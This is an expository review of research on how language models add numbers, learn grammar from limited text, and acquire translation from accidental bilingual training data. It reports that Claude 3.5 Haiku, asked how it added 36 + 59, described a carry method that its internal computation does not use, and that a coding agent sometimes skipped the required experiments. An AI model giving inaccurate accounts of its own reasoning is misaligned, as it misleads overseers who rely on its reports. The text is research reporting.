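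Kantamneni and Tegmark expected the MLPs to use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they couldn't isolate that computation, so their explanation is missing the addition itself. This gap is serious because a model can represent both numbers well without combining them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a small Llama model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, in which a simple classifier could read off the last digit of each number but hardly ever the last digit of the sum.

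The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, though Llama3.1-8B is the best of the three at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the poorer fit is due to its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities together, and think the model probably uses a modified method.

The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common on sums that need a carry, which counts against a failure to carry as the explanation. Numbers 10 apart, such as 85 and 95, have the same position on the circles for $T = 2$, 5 and 10, and are only a tenth of a turn apart on the circle for $T = 100$. If the correct answer were 95 and all four circles had equal weight, 95 would score 4.0, 85 would score 3.8 and 94 only 1.1.

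Circles with small values of $T$ help a model add because they separate neighbouring numbers, which are so close together on a line that small errors matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of the numbers ($R^2 = 0.997$). But for answers below 100, adding along this line gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

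### Tracing 36 + 59 through a substitute model

Researchers at Anthropic traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that the company released in 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs. It has up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active on any token, and it learns to reproduce the output of every MLP.
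2. Run the original model on one prompt. Keep its attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. These corrections are called error nodes.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to each later one that it affects. Its strength is the first feature's activity times the weight between them, so the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
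4. Remove the weak arrows and features, then group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress groups of features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two paths for computing 36 + 59. In the first, which estimates the sum roughly, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which tracks last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. If the rough path narrows the answer to, say, 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. No carrying is necessary, because the rough path already estimates the whole sum.

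The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the substitute needs such entries. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature detected every sum of 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so at least one of them must also be high enough, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. A layer of narrower features between the numbers and their sum avoids this.

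The table also shows how the model can answer sums it has never seen. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and training text contains plenty of examples of each.

The same table entry is also active outside ordinary sums, where a memorised answer to "36+59=" would not help. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

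When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for 95 in this conversation had the same features as before, and nothing in it corresponded to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The method the model described is only a candidate explanation of how it adds. It appears to be wrong about the tens digit, though the part about 6 and 9 is close.

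### What the substitute leaves out

The corrections make the substitute's output match the original's exactly on the prompt under study, so a match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. Without corrections, the largest substitute for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the uncorrected substitute produced the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts.

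An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph can't show where its contribution came from. The graph also can't explain why attention moved information from one position to another, because the attention patterns are fixed. This probably matters less for 36 + 59 than for a multiple-choice question, where most of the interesting computation happens in attention.

The evidence for the two paths therefore comes from changes to Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. If the same pattern held, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 would give 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Still, both times only the last digit changed, and suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit path, which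 is good evidence that the paths are largely separate.

It is weaker evidence that the graph is complete. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams reproduce, so they have no figure comparable to the 0.96 for Llama3-8B. Their predictions about the effects of suppressing a feature were fairly accurate one layer later but got worse over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes.

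### One computation or several?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the model at different levels of detail. A neuron for results that leave remainder 5 when divided by 10, a position on the $T = 10$ circle and Haiku's last-digit path all carry information about the last digit of 95. Neurons for a range of results, the $T = 100$ circle and the rough path all carry information about its size. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as broadly in line with both earlier accounts, though they found some that waves don't describe well, such as features for sums that begin with 9.

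Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the neurons to the circles directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model works out 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a circle of 12 months. When the researchers patched the internal values for "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model usually answered February. Patching in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

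The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Individually, the neurons appear to follow narrow rules, but together they build the circles. This also supports a version of the helix account in Llama, where the earlier evidence was weakest. However, the circles don't seem to fully explain how the model adds, because the researchers had to make them ten times stronger than normal to steer its answers reliably.

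In a fourth description, separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in Llama 3 8B. For example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 and replaced the units neurons' values with those from 261 + 512. If the groups are separate, the answer should change from 578 to 573, with only the last digit coming from the second sum. Over 200 pairs of sums, such swaps produced the expected answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. These sums involved no carrying, so the results could reflect either a circuit for the tens digit or a rough estimate of the whole sum. Baeumel and colleagues report from a supplementary experiment that sums with carrying use the same mechanisms.

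The size of the mechanism depends heavily on the test. In 8-billion-weight Llama models, Feucht and colleagues count 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer, that had to serve four different tasks. Nikankin and colleagues count 1.5% of the neurons per layer. Baeumel and colleagues count around 60% per layer, but those neurons only had to vary with a digit.

The accounts may really disagree about whether the model combines last digits with a table or by rotation around a circle. A table could have one wrong entry while the rest work, whereas a fault in the rotation should affect many sums. But the substitute for Haiku consists of features that add up contributions and apply a threshold, so it would probably split even a smooth rotation into table entries. The table could therefore be partly a product of the tool. The model could also use both methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using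 Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a related task, cautions that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in one model.

### Is a list of rules a mechanism?

Nikankin and colleagues list the parts of a mechanism and what each one does. The organisation is simple, because the neurons just add to the scores of possible answers and the network gives the answer with the highest score. For someone who thought that a network must either memorise sums or run a program, this is enough to show how a third option could work. The list is also much shorter than a table of answers, with 3,200 neurons for about half a million sums.

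The list is less useful for predicting which sums the model will get wrong. The failed problems had more rule neurons than the successful ones, so predicting errors also requires knowing how strongly each neuron responds and how much it adds to each answer. A rule that fits a neuron only loosely doesn't provide this. A stricter test is to replace the neurons with their descriptions and see whether the network still works. This worked for most of the MLP units in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas did about three quarters as well as the real values. Nikankin and colleagues' 0.96 comes from a circuit that still contains the real neurons, so it supports their choice of components more than their descriptions.

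Other evidence suggests the rules are more than patterns in one kind of plot. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in three Llama models, the neurons largely follow the same rules when a problem is written in words or computer code instead of symbols. Agreement was lower for division, possibly because fewer division problems have whole-number answers.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that what people call "the" addition circuit is really several parallel computations. Each is ambiguous alone, but together they determine the answer. On this view, a mechanism can have many parts as long as someone can explain how they fit together. Feucht and colleagues' groups come closer to such an explanation than a list of separate rules does.

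### Agents that describe circuits

Writing and checking thousands of descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the job to language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, a system in which a language model agent writes and runs its own experiments on another network. For each component of a known circuit, the agent records how the component behaves, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, the agent proposes another role, trying up to three roles in all.

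They first tried it on 84 small transformers built to follow known programs, where the right descriptions were available. The best agents chose the correct type of role for 79% of components and correctly described the whole task for 83% of the networks.

They then gave HYVE a circuit from Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. It has ten components, including some that look important but have little effect when removed. Human judges compared the agents' descriptions with roles that the researchers had worked out from their own interventions:

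| Model running the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had described the small networks best, but on the real circuit it often assumed that a component whose output pointed to the right answer helped produce it. Newer models have replaced all three, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The task was easier than the one Nikankin and colleagues faced, because the agents received the circuit ready-made and had to describe only ten whole heads and MLPs.

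Requiring the test seems to matter. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the small networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. It described the overall tasks as accurately as HYVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from sample inputs and outputs and never loaded the network.

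## Grammar learned from text alone

To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, English speakers move "is" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence, or to move the main clause's "is". These rules give different results only for sentences like "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the main clause's "is" gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while moving the first one gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" By about age five, children consistently use the right rule, although sentences that could show which rule is right make up well under 1% of what adults say to them.

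Linguists following Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with linguistic knowledge that steers them to the right rule. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, set out roughly as follows:

1. A learner has to find the right rule $h_0$ in a set of possible rules $H = \{h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n\}$.
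2. The sentences the learner hears are finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and don't rule out most of the others.
3. Learners reliably arrive at $h_0$ anyway.
4. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this.
5. So learners must have biases specific to language that guide them to $h_0$.

The argument goes from the premise that nobody can see how something could happen (step 4) to the conclusion that it can't happen (step 5). A network that learned grammar without such biases would show that this inference fails.

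Step 2 is also open to question, because it depends on what counts as evidence. Adults rarely correct children's grammar, so children mostly have to learn from correct sentences. Some of these are examples of the construction itself (direct evidence), and others are examples of related constructions (indirect evidence). The argument holds only if both are insufficient, and it's much easier to count direct examples than to show that nothing else in the language helps.

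### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi argues that language models learn grammar from text alone. Engineers did not build in rules about which noun "herself" can refer to, or which phrases a question word can move out of, yet the models handle most such constructions. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, it moved the correct "is" to the front. Linguists had long insisted that nobody could learn grammar from an unrestricted range of possibilities, but Piantadosi thinks these models do.

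In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz reply that the models get far more text than any child. Children hear at most about ten million words a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which a child would need some 30,000 years to hear. Piantadosi had conceded that models get at least a few thousand times as much language as children, but pointed to evidence that they learn most syntax from the first 10 to 100 million words. He also predicted that small changes to the architecture would make it possible to learn from little data.

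Kodner and colleagues' other main reply is that networks have biases that nobody put there deliberately: "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained several architectures on a small set of examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule, like moving the main "is", and a linear one, like moving the first "is". Transformers and recurrent networks with attention apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks and recurrent networks without attention learned the linear one.

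The evidence on whether neural networks are biased towards hierarchy is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites another study that found no such bias in several kinds of network. But it notes that engineers designed attention to find dependencies between distant words, so a transformer may start with something like the preference Chomsky attributed to children.

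Kodner and colleagues add a result from learning theory: no procedure can learn every computable language from arbitrary data with feasible amounts of time and data. Any network that learns from child-sized data must therefore favour some grammars over others, and they ask what such a bias could be if not a form of innate grammar. It could be, for instance, a general preference for simple patterns, which would also help with music or chess. The theorem shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must be specific to language, which is the claim in step 5. If every bias counted as innate grammar, Piantadosi would have no reason to deny that children have an innate grammar.

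### A beautiful five days

The dispute over indirect evidence is easier to test, because an experimenter can remove a construction from the training text and train again. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. A search of their corpus of about 100 million words found 2,448 sentences with the construction, or 0.02% of the total. They trained 12-layer transformers with and without these sentences, using three seeds per condition and adding other text so that every network saw the same number of tokens.

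The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each came with four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald scored each version $C$ by

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\,\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{prefix})}{p_u(C)}$$

where $|C|$ is its length, $p_m$ is the probability the network gives it after the preceding words, and $p_u$ is the probability one would expect from the frequencies of its tokens alone. Dividing by $p_u$ keeps rare words from lowering the score. A network got an item right only if the correct version outscored all four corruptions.

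| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on the full corpus | about 70% |
| Trained without the construction | 47% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B | 83% |
| Counts of two- or four-word sequences | 0% |

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. If a network scored all five versions at random, the correct one would score highest 20% of the time. Either way, 47% is far above chance. Their search could have missed some examples, so they also tested how much a network could learn from a few stray ones. They put 300 of the full corpus's examples into a scrambled order, which made almost no difference to how well networks did on that order.

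When the corpus contained scrambled phrases like "ninety whopping a pages" in place of the real construction, the networks scored 37% on the scrambled order and about 43% on the real one. They did better on a construction they had never seen than on one they had seen a couple of thousand times, so something else in English must have been helping.

To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed possible relatives as well:

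- **"The beautiful five days".** Removing about 16,000 phrases with "the" or another determiner made almost no difference.
- **"A few days" and "five miles is a long way".** Both treat a plural measurement as a single thing. Removing them made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average.
- **Adjectives after "a".** In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do. Making the frequencies equal also had a large effect.

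Removing an equally large random set of sentences did less damage, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain these results. The effect of adjectives after "a" may be fairly superficial, since it also showed up in simple counts of four-word sequences, while the effect of the measurements didn't. This part of the experiment measured only the score of the correct phrase, not whether it still scored higher than the corrupted versions, so it doesn't show how much of the 47% depended on each relative.

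The related constructions mattered much less when the corpus still contained the construction itself. Direct and indirect evidence can therefore partly replace each other, just as a network might learn to add from either textbooks or forum posts. An experimenter who had removed only phrases like "a few days" could easily have concluded that they hardly mattered. Networks also usually did better when the direct examples they saw had a wider variety of adjectives and nouns.

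One odd phrase may not be typical of grammar. Other researchers have applied the same approach, which they call filtered corpus training, to a wide range of constructions from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other isn't. They removed a type of construction from the training text, retrained the network, and checked whether it still gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy fell relatively little. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, were worse than transformers at predicting text but were no more affected by the removals. So the ability to generalise from indirect evidence doesn't seem to come from a bias peculiar to transformers.

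### Training on a child's share of words

Removing a construction from the training text doesn't answer the objection about quantity if the remaining text is still far more than a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023, limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. In its first round, the best entries were comparable to Llama 2 on measures of grammar and language understanding. But as Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, many of the top entries went through their text hundreds or thousands of times. A hundred passes through 100 million words means processing ten billion, so these networks got far more practice than a child does, even though the amount of distinct text was comparable.

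The organisers have since closed some of this gap. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the current limit as ten passes, with no restriction on computation. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words to hide during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Earlier rounds used only English, so they couldn't show whether the same training methods work for languages with different grammars.

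The training text is another weakness. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first round's text was language a child might encounter, and much of the rest came from sources like Wikipedia. The competition also rewards whatever scores best, so a winning entry shows that an approach works but not which part of it mattered.

Yang and colleagues tested the original argument more directly. They trained transformers, LSTMs and simple word-sequence models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of what a child hears by age five range from about 6 to 60 million words. In the three smaller sets, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. The researchers then tested the models on four constructions that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar, including questions like the one about the barking dog. Another was the contraction "wanna". English speakers say "When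 do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" Children judge these as adults do by about age four, although nobody tells them the second is wrong.

The neural networks did better than chance after training on only 10 million words, but with more text they improved less efficiently than children do. This comparison is rough because researchers test children differently. Yang and colleagues also tried building in three biases, two of them specific to language. These improved the networks' grammar in general but didn't consistently help with the four constructions.

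These results count against the idea that innate syntax is the only possible route to such rules. But step 3 of the argument is that children *reliably* find the right rule, and scoring above chance is a much lower standard. Another team used stricter tests and found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn some of the limits on where question words can move.

### Attention to grammatical neighbours

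Unlike the researchers behind these experiments, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, looked inside the network. They did this while training BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One might attend from a verb to its object, and another from a noun to its adjective. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and measured it by how often they could identify a word's grammatical partner from the attention patterns.

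In three runs with different seeds, the structure appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply soon afterwards. The jumps remained under continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them.

To see whether the accuracy depended on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to what training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

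Here $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in $D(x_i)$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it.

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the jump in grammatical accuracy did not occur. This kind of evidence was missing for induction heads and few-shot learning.

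Rewarding the structure throughout training helped early on but made the final network worse. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better network at step 100,000 than ordinary training did, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with some other useful strategy, which appears at about step 6,000 if the penalty is on. Keeping the penalty on beyond that point did lasting damage.

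However, the penalty would obstruct nearly any method of getting agreement right. To decide between "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", a network needs information about "dogs" when it processes the verb, and penalising attention between the two words interferes with that. So the experiment gives good evidence that BERT's grammatical accuracy depends on moving information between grammatically related words. It provides less evidence about what the network does with that information, which a full mechanism would have to include.

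### What one success can refute

How a network can learn grammar and how a child could are separate questions, and a network can help with the second even if nobody understands how it works. Let $G$ mean that a learner acquires the grammar, $D$ that it does so from data no richer than a child's, and $K$ that it starts with innate linguistic knowledge. The strong version of Chomsky's argument claims that

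$$G \wedge D \wedge \neg K \ \text{ is impossible.}$$

A single learner for which $G$ and $D$ are true and $K$ is false refutes the claim, however the learner did it, because whatever happens is possible. Similarly, if a lock opens without its key, the claim that nobody can open it without the key is wrong, even if nobody saw how it was opened.

The replies to Piantadosi all deny that large language models are such a case. Critics who complain about quantity deny $D$, and those who complain about hidden biases deny $\neg K$. Others deny $G$. Kodner and colleagues suspect that networks pass grammar tests by exploiting accidental clues in the sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument concerns what people know about their language, not just which sentences they produce. A network could produce the right questions while representing the language completely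 differently from how people do.

These replies seem enough to defend the strong claim against the example of ChatGPT, but they don't defend narrower claims. Misra and Mahowald's experiment refutes the claim that a learner must see examples of constructions like "a beautiful five days" before it can distinguish them from corrupted versions at better than chance. Defenders of innate grammar often rely on claims of this sort when they argue that the crucial sentences are too rare.

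A network's failure to learn a grammatical rule proves much less than a success would. If a network doesn't learn a rule from 10 million words, its design and training were not sufficient to learn it from that data, but another network without innate grammar might still succeed.

Suzuki and Sugawara compare language models with the very simple models that economists use to test claims of necessity. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin when fewer than about 30% of its neighbors were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated. They did not resemble families looking for houses, but the result undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that a language model can likewise provide a how-possibly explanation of human language without resembling a brain. Like Dray's ladder, it removes a reason for thinking that something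 is impossible, but it is at most a candidate explanation of how children learn language.

They add that the scenario has to be credible to people who know the subject. Credibility matters more for Schelling's coins, which only stand for people, than for a claim about learners in general, because a trained network is itself a learner. It becomes important when the claim is about children.

Suzuki and Sugawara place how-possibly and how-actually explanations at opposite ends of a scale. In their view, BabyLM moves language models towards the how-actually end by making their training data more like a child's. But a network trained on exactly the sentences a child hears could still learn in a quite different way. Child-sized data mainly makes the network a better counterexample, because it makes $D$ true. To explain how people actually learn grammar, a model would also have to reproduce human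 behaviour and correspond to what happens in the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara find that current models fall short on both. For example, the models underestimate how much trouble people have with sentences whose early words suggest the wrong structure.

### From networks to people

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the usual obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is a lack of evidence connecting the network to the world, rather than ignorance of its internal workings. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty". Schelling's model was transparent, but for years it showed only how segregation could arise, until surveys gave some evidence that people's preferences about neighbours affect where they move.

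Sullivan then compares two opaque networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is closely connected with cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The other predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Since the two networks are equally opaque, the difference in what we can learn from them must come from evidence outside them.

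Sullivan's critics reply that the two kinds of ignorance can't be separated so neatly. Schelling chose the rules of his model and could state them in a sentence, whereas a network's rules come from training and may be unknown to everyone. If we don't know which features a network uses, we can't tell whether it succeeds for reasons that also hold in the world. One network for deciding which patients to admit to hospital predicted well overall but was dangerously wrong about some patients, because it had learned a misleading correlation. On this view, finding out that the dating-site network used grooming already meant understanding something about the network, and it also showed that the link to hormones was missing.

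The critics are right when a claim is about how people do something. To ask whether children learn a construction as a network does, researchers have to know something about how the network learns it, though not necessarily its circuits. Misra and Mahowald found, without looking inside their networks, that measurement phrases like "a few days" helped the networks learn "a beautiful five days". That is a fact about the networks' training, and researchers could look for the same dependence in people. They could check whether children who hear more phrases like "a few days" accept "a beautiful five days" earlier, even if they have never heard it.

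Some uses of language models need no link to children. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that a model can be a good model of a language, by capturing which sentences are possible and how likely they are, without revealing what causes those patterns. Kepler similarly described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing about gravity. Such a model could be very useful to a linguist who wants to describe the patterns of English, but it wouldn't explain how a five-year-old comes to move the right "is" when forming a question.

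## Translation and hazardous biology: abilities traced to particular training text

In the experiments on English grammar, researchers removed one construction at a time from a network's training text. Others have removed nearly every translated passage, or most of the material on one branch of biology.

The work on translation began with the question of how PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google described in 2022, could translate well, especially into English. Translation systems had usually learned from millions of sentences paired with their translations. PaLM had no such training and learned only to predict text.

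### Thirty million accidental translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data for translations included by accident. They used a program to label the language of each token, and counted a piece of text as bilingual if it had long enough runs of both English and another language. Across the 44 languages they checked, 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual.

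In a sample of 100 of the English-French pieces, only a fifth contained ordinary translations. Others were conversations that switched languages, foreign titles in bibliographies, or unrelated texts that happened to share a web page. The researchers then matched sentences within each piece using a second network, which gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. They found over 30 million translated pairs, in 0.34% of the pieces. Widely used languages had more than a million pairs, and every language they checked had at least thousands.

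The pairs were good enough to learn from. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. A system trained on as many pairs from a standard research collection scored 38.1.

The data also contained examples of how to ask for a translation. Researchers usually prompted PaLM with the English name of a language and a colon, such as "French:". This format was common in the data, but so was the language's own name, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues used the language's own name to request translations out of English, without giving any example translations, the share of answers in the right language rose from 69% to 97%, so PaLM had some ability that the usual prompts had not brought out.

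Like Dray's ladder, the accidental translations answer the question by revealing something that the people asking had assumed was absent. They don't explain how the network translates. Nor does finding them show that PaLM needed them, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them. At each step they replaced the text they removed with text from the next category. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt:

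| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translated pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Also without other bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Also without other non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translated pairs, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples, cut the smaller model's score by more than half but lowered the larger model's by less than two points. If the effect keeps shrinking as models grow, PaLM may have depended on the pairs very little, though nobody retrained PaLM to find out. The accidental translations therefore do more to make PaLM's ability to translate unsurprising than to explain its actual performance.

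The 17.3 in the last row is odd, because that model was supposed to have been trained only on English text. It could translate only from languages that use the Latin alphabet. It may have relied on words that resemble English ones, or on non-English text that the language detector had missed.

### "English" models that had read other languages

Foreign text had already turned up in other supposedly English data. Researchers had reported that models trained on English did surprisingly well in languages apparently absent from their training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector over six commonly used collections of English text. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. This was always less than 1% of the collection,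 which can still be a lot of text when the collection is very large. One collection still had plenty of foreign text after its makers had filtered it to keep only English.

T5, an English model from Google, labelled parts of speech in German and Portuguese more accurately than a version of BERT trained on many languages. RoBERTa, another English model, performed better in languages that had more text in its training data, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 when the researchers left its weights unchanged. Grammatical similarity to English mattered less. The correlation for T5 was only 0.13, partly because its vocabulary couldn't represent many non-Latin characters.

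These correlations can't show what would happen without the foreign text. A language with more text on the web might also be easier for an English model for another reason, such as sharing more words with English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say the obvious test is to retrain on text verified as English, but they consider this nearly impossible because language detectors make mistakes and the collections are too large to check by hand.

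Foreign text can also appear in an English document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2's English training data included lines such as "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile". GPT-2 could manage some basic French. A filter that keeps or discards whole documents would probably have kept that line.

### What survives without bilingual pages

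Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested more precisely what bilingual text contributes. They trained twelve models with 1.35 billion weights, each on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents were bilingual. Of these, 14% contained translations, as on Airbnb pages and in theses with abstracts in two languages. Another 72% mixed languages without translating, which linguists call code-switching. The researchers removed all the bilingual documents, then tried putting each kind back:

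| Training text | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Translated documents put back | 20.2 |
| Code-switching documents put back | 12.4 |

Translated documents, roughly 0.3% of the total, account for most of the difference. Putting them back is stronger evidence than removal alone, because it shows that the models did not perform worse merely from having less text. The code-switching documents were about five times as common but helped much less.

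The English-German model trained without bilingual documents answered in German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on ordinary web text. When it didn't answer in German, it mostly repeated the English. When it did, its translations were vague. For example, it translated "his kids and his wife" as "his family and his wife".

Shao and colleagues then measured how often the vector for a sentence in a middle layer was closest to the vector for its translation. The rate was 93.7% for the model trained with bilingual documents and 92.5% for the one trained without them. For single words, it fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. So a model can learn from separate texts in each language to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, but it needs translations to match individual words well. This fits the vague German output, which kept the gist but lost the details.

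Other abilities that involve two languages held up better. In one test, the model read a passage in one language and answered a question about it in another. Training without bilingual documents lowered its score from 30.4 to 27.5. In a similar test where the answer was in the language of the passage, the score rose from 21.7 to 23.2.

Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding also changed little, but some of these results aren't evidence that an ability survived. On four-option science questions in German, the model trained with bilingual documents scored 22.9% and the model trained without them scored 24.1%. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so neither model had the ability being tested.

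Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, got a different result when one language was scarce. They trained a model on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. Replacing the mixed-language documents with single-language ones raised its perplexity on Chinese text from 40.5 to 66.0. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The model's vectors for English and Chinese sentences also matched much less well.

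A model trained on little Chinese may depend more on text that connects Chinese to English. But about half of the Chinese documents contained some English, often names such as "Microsoft", so removing them probably changed the mix of subjects too. The new model also wasn't trained on English names inside Chinese sentences, which could raise its perplexity even if its Chinese was just as good.

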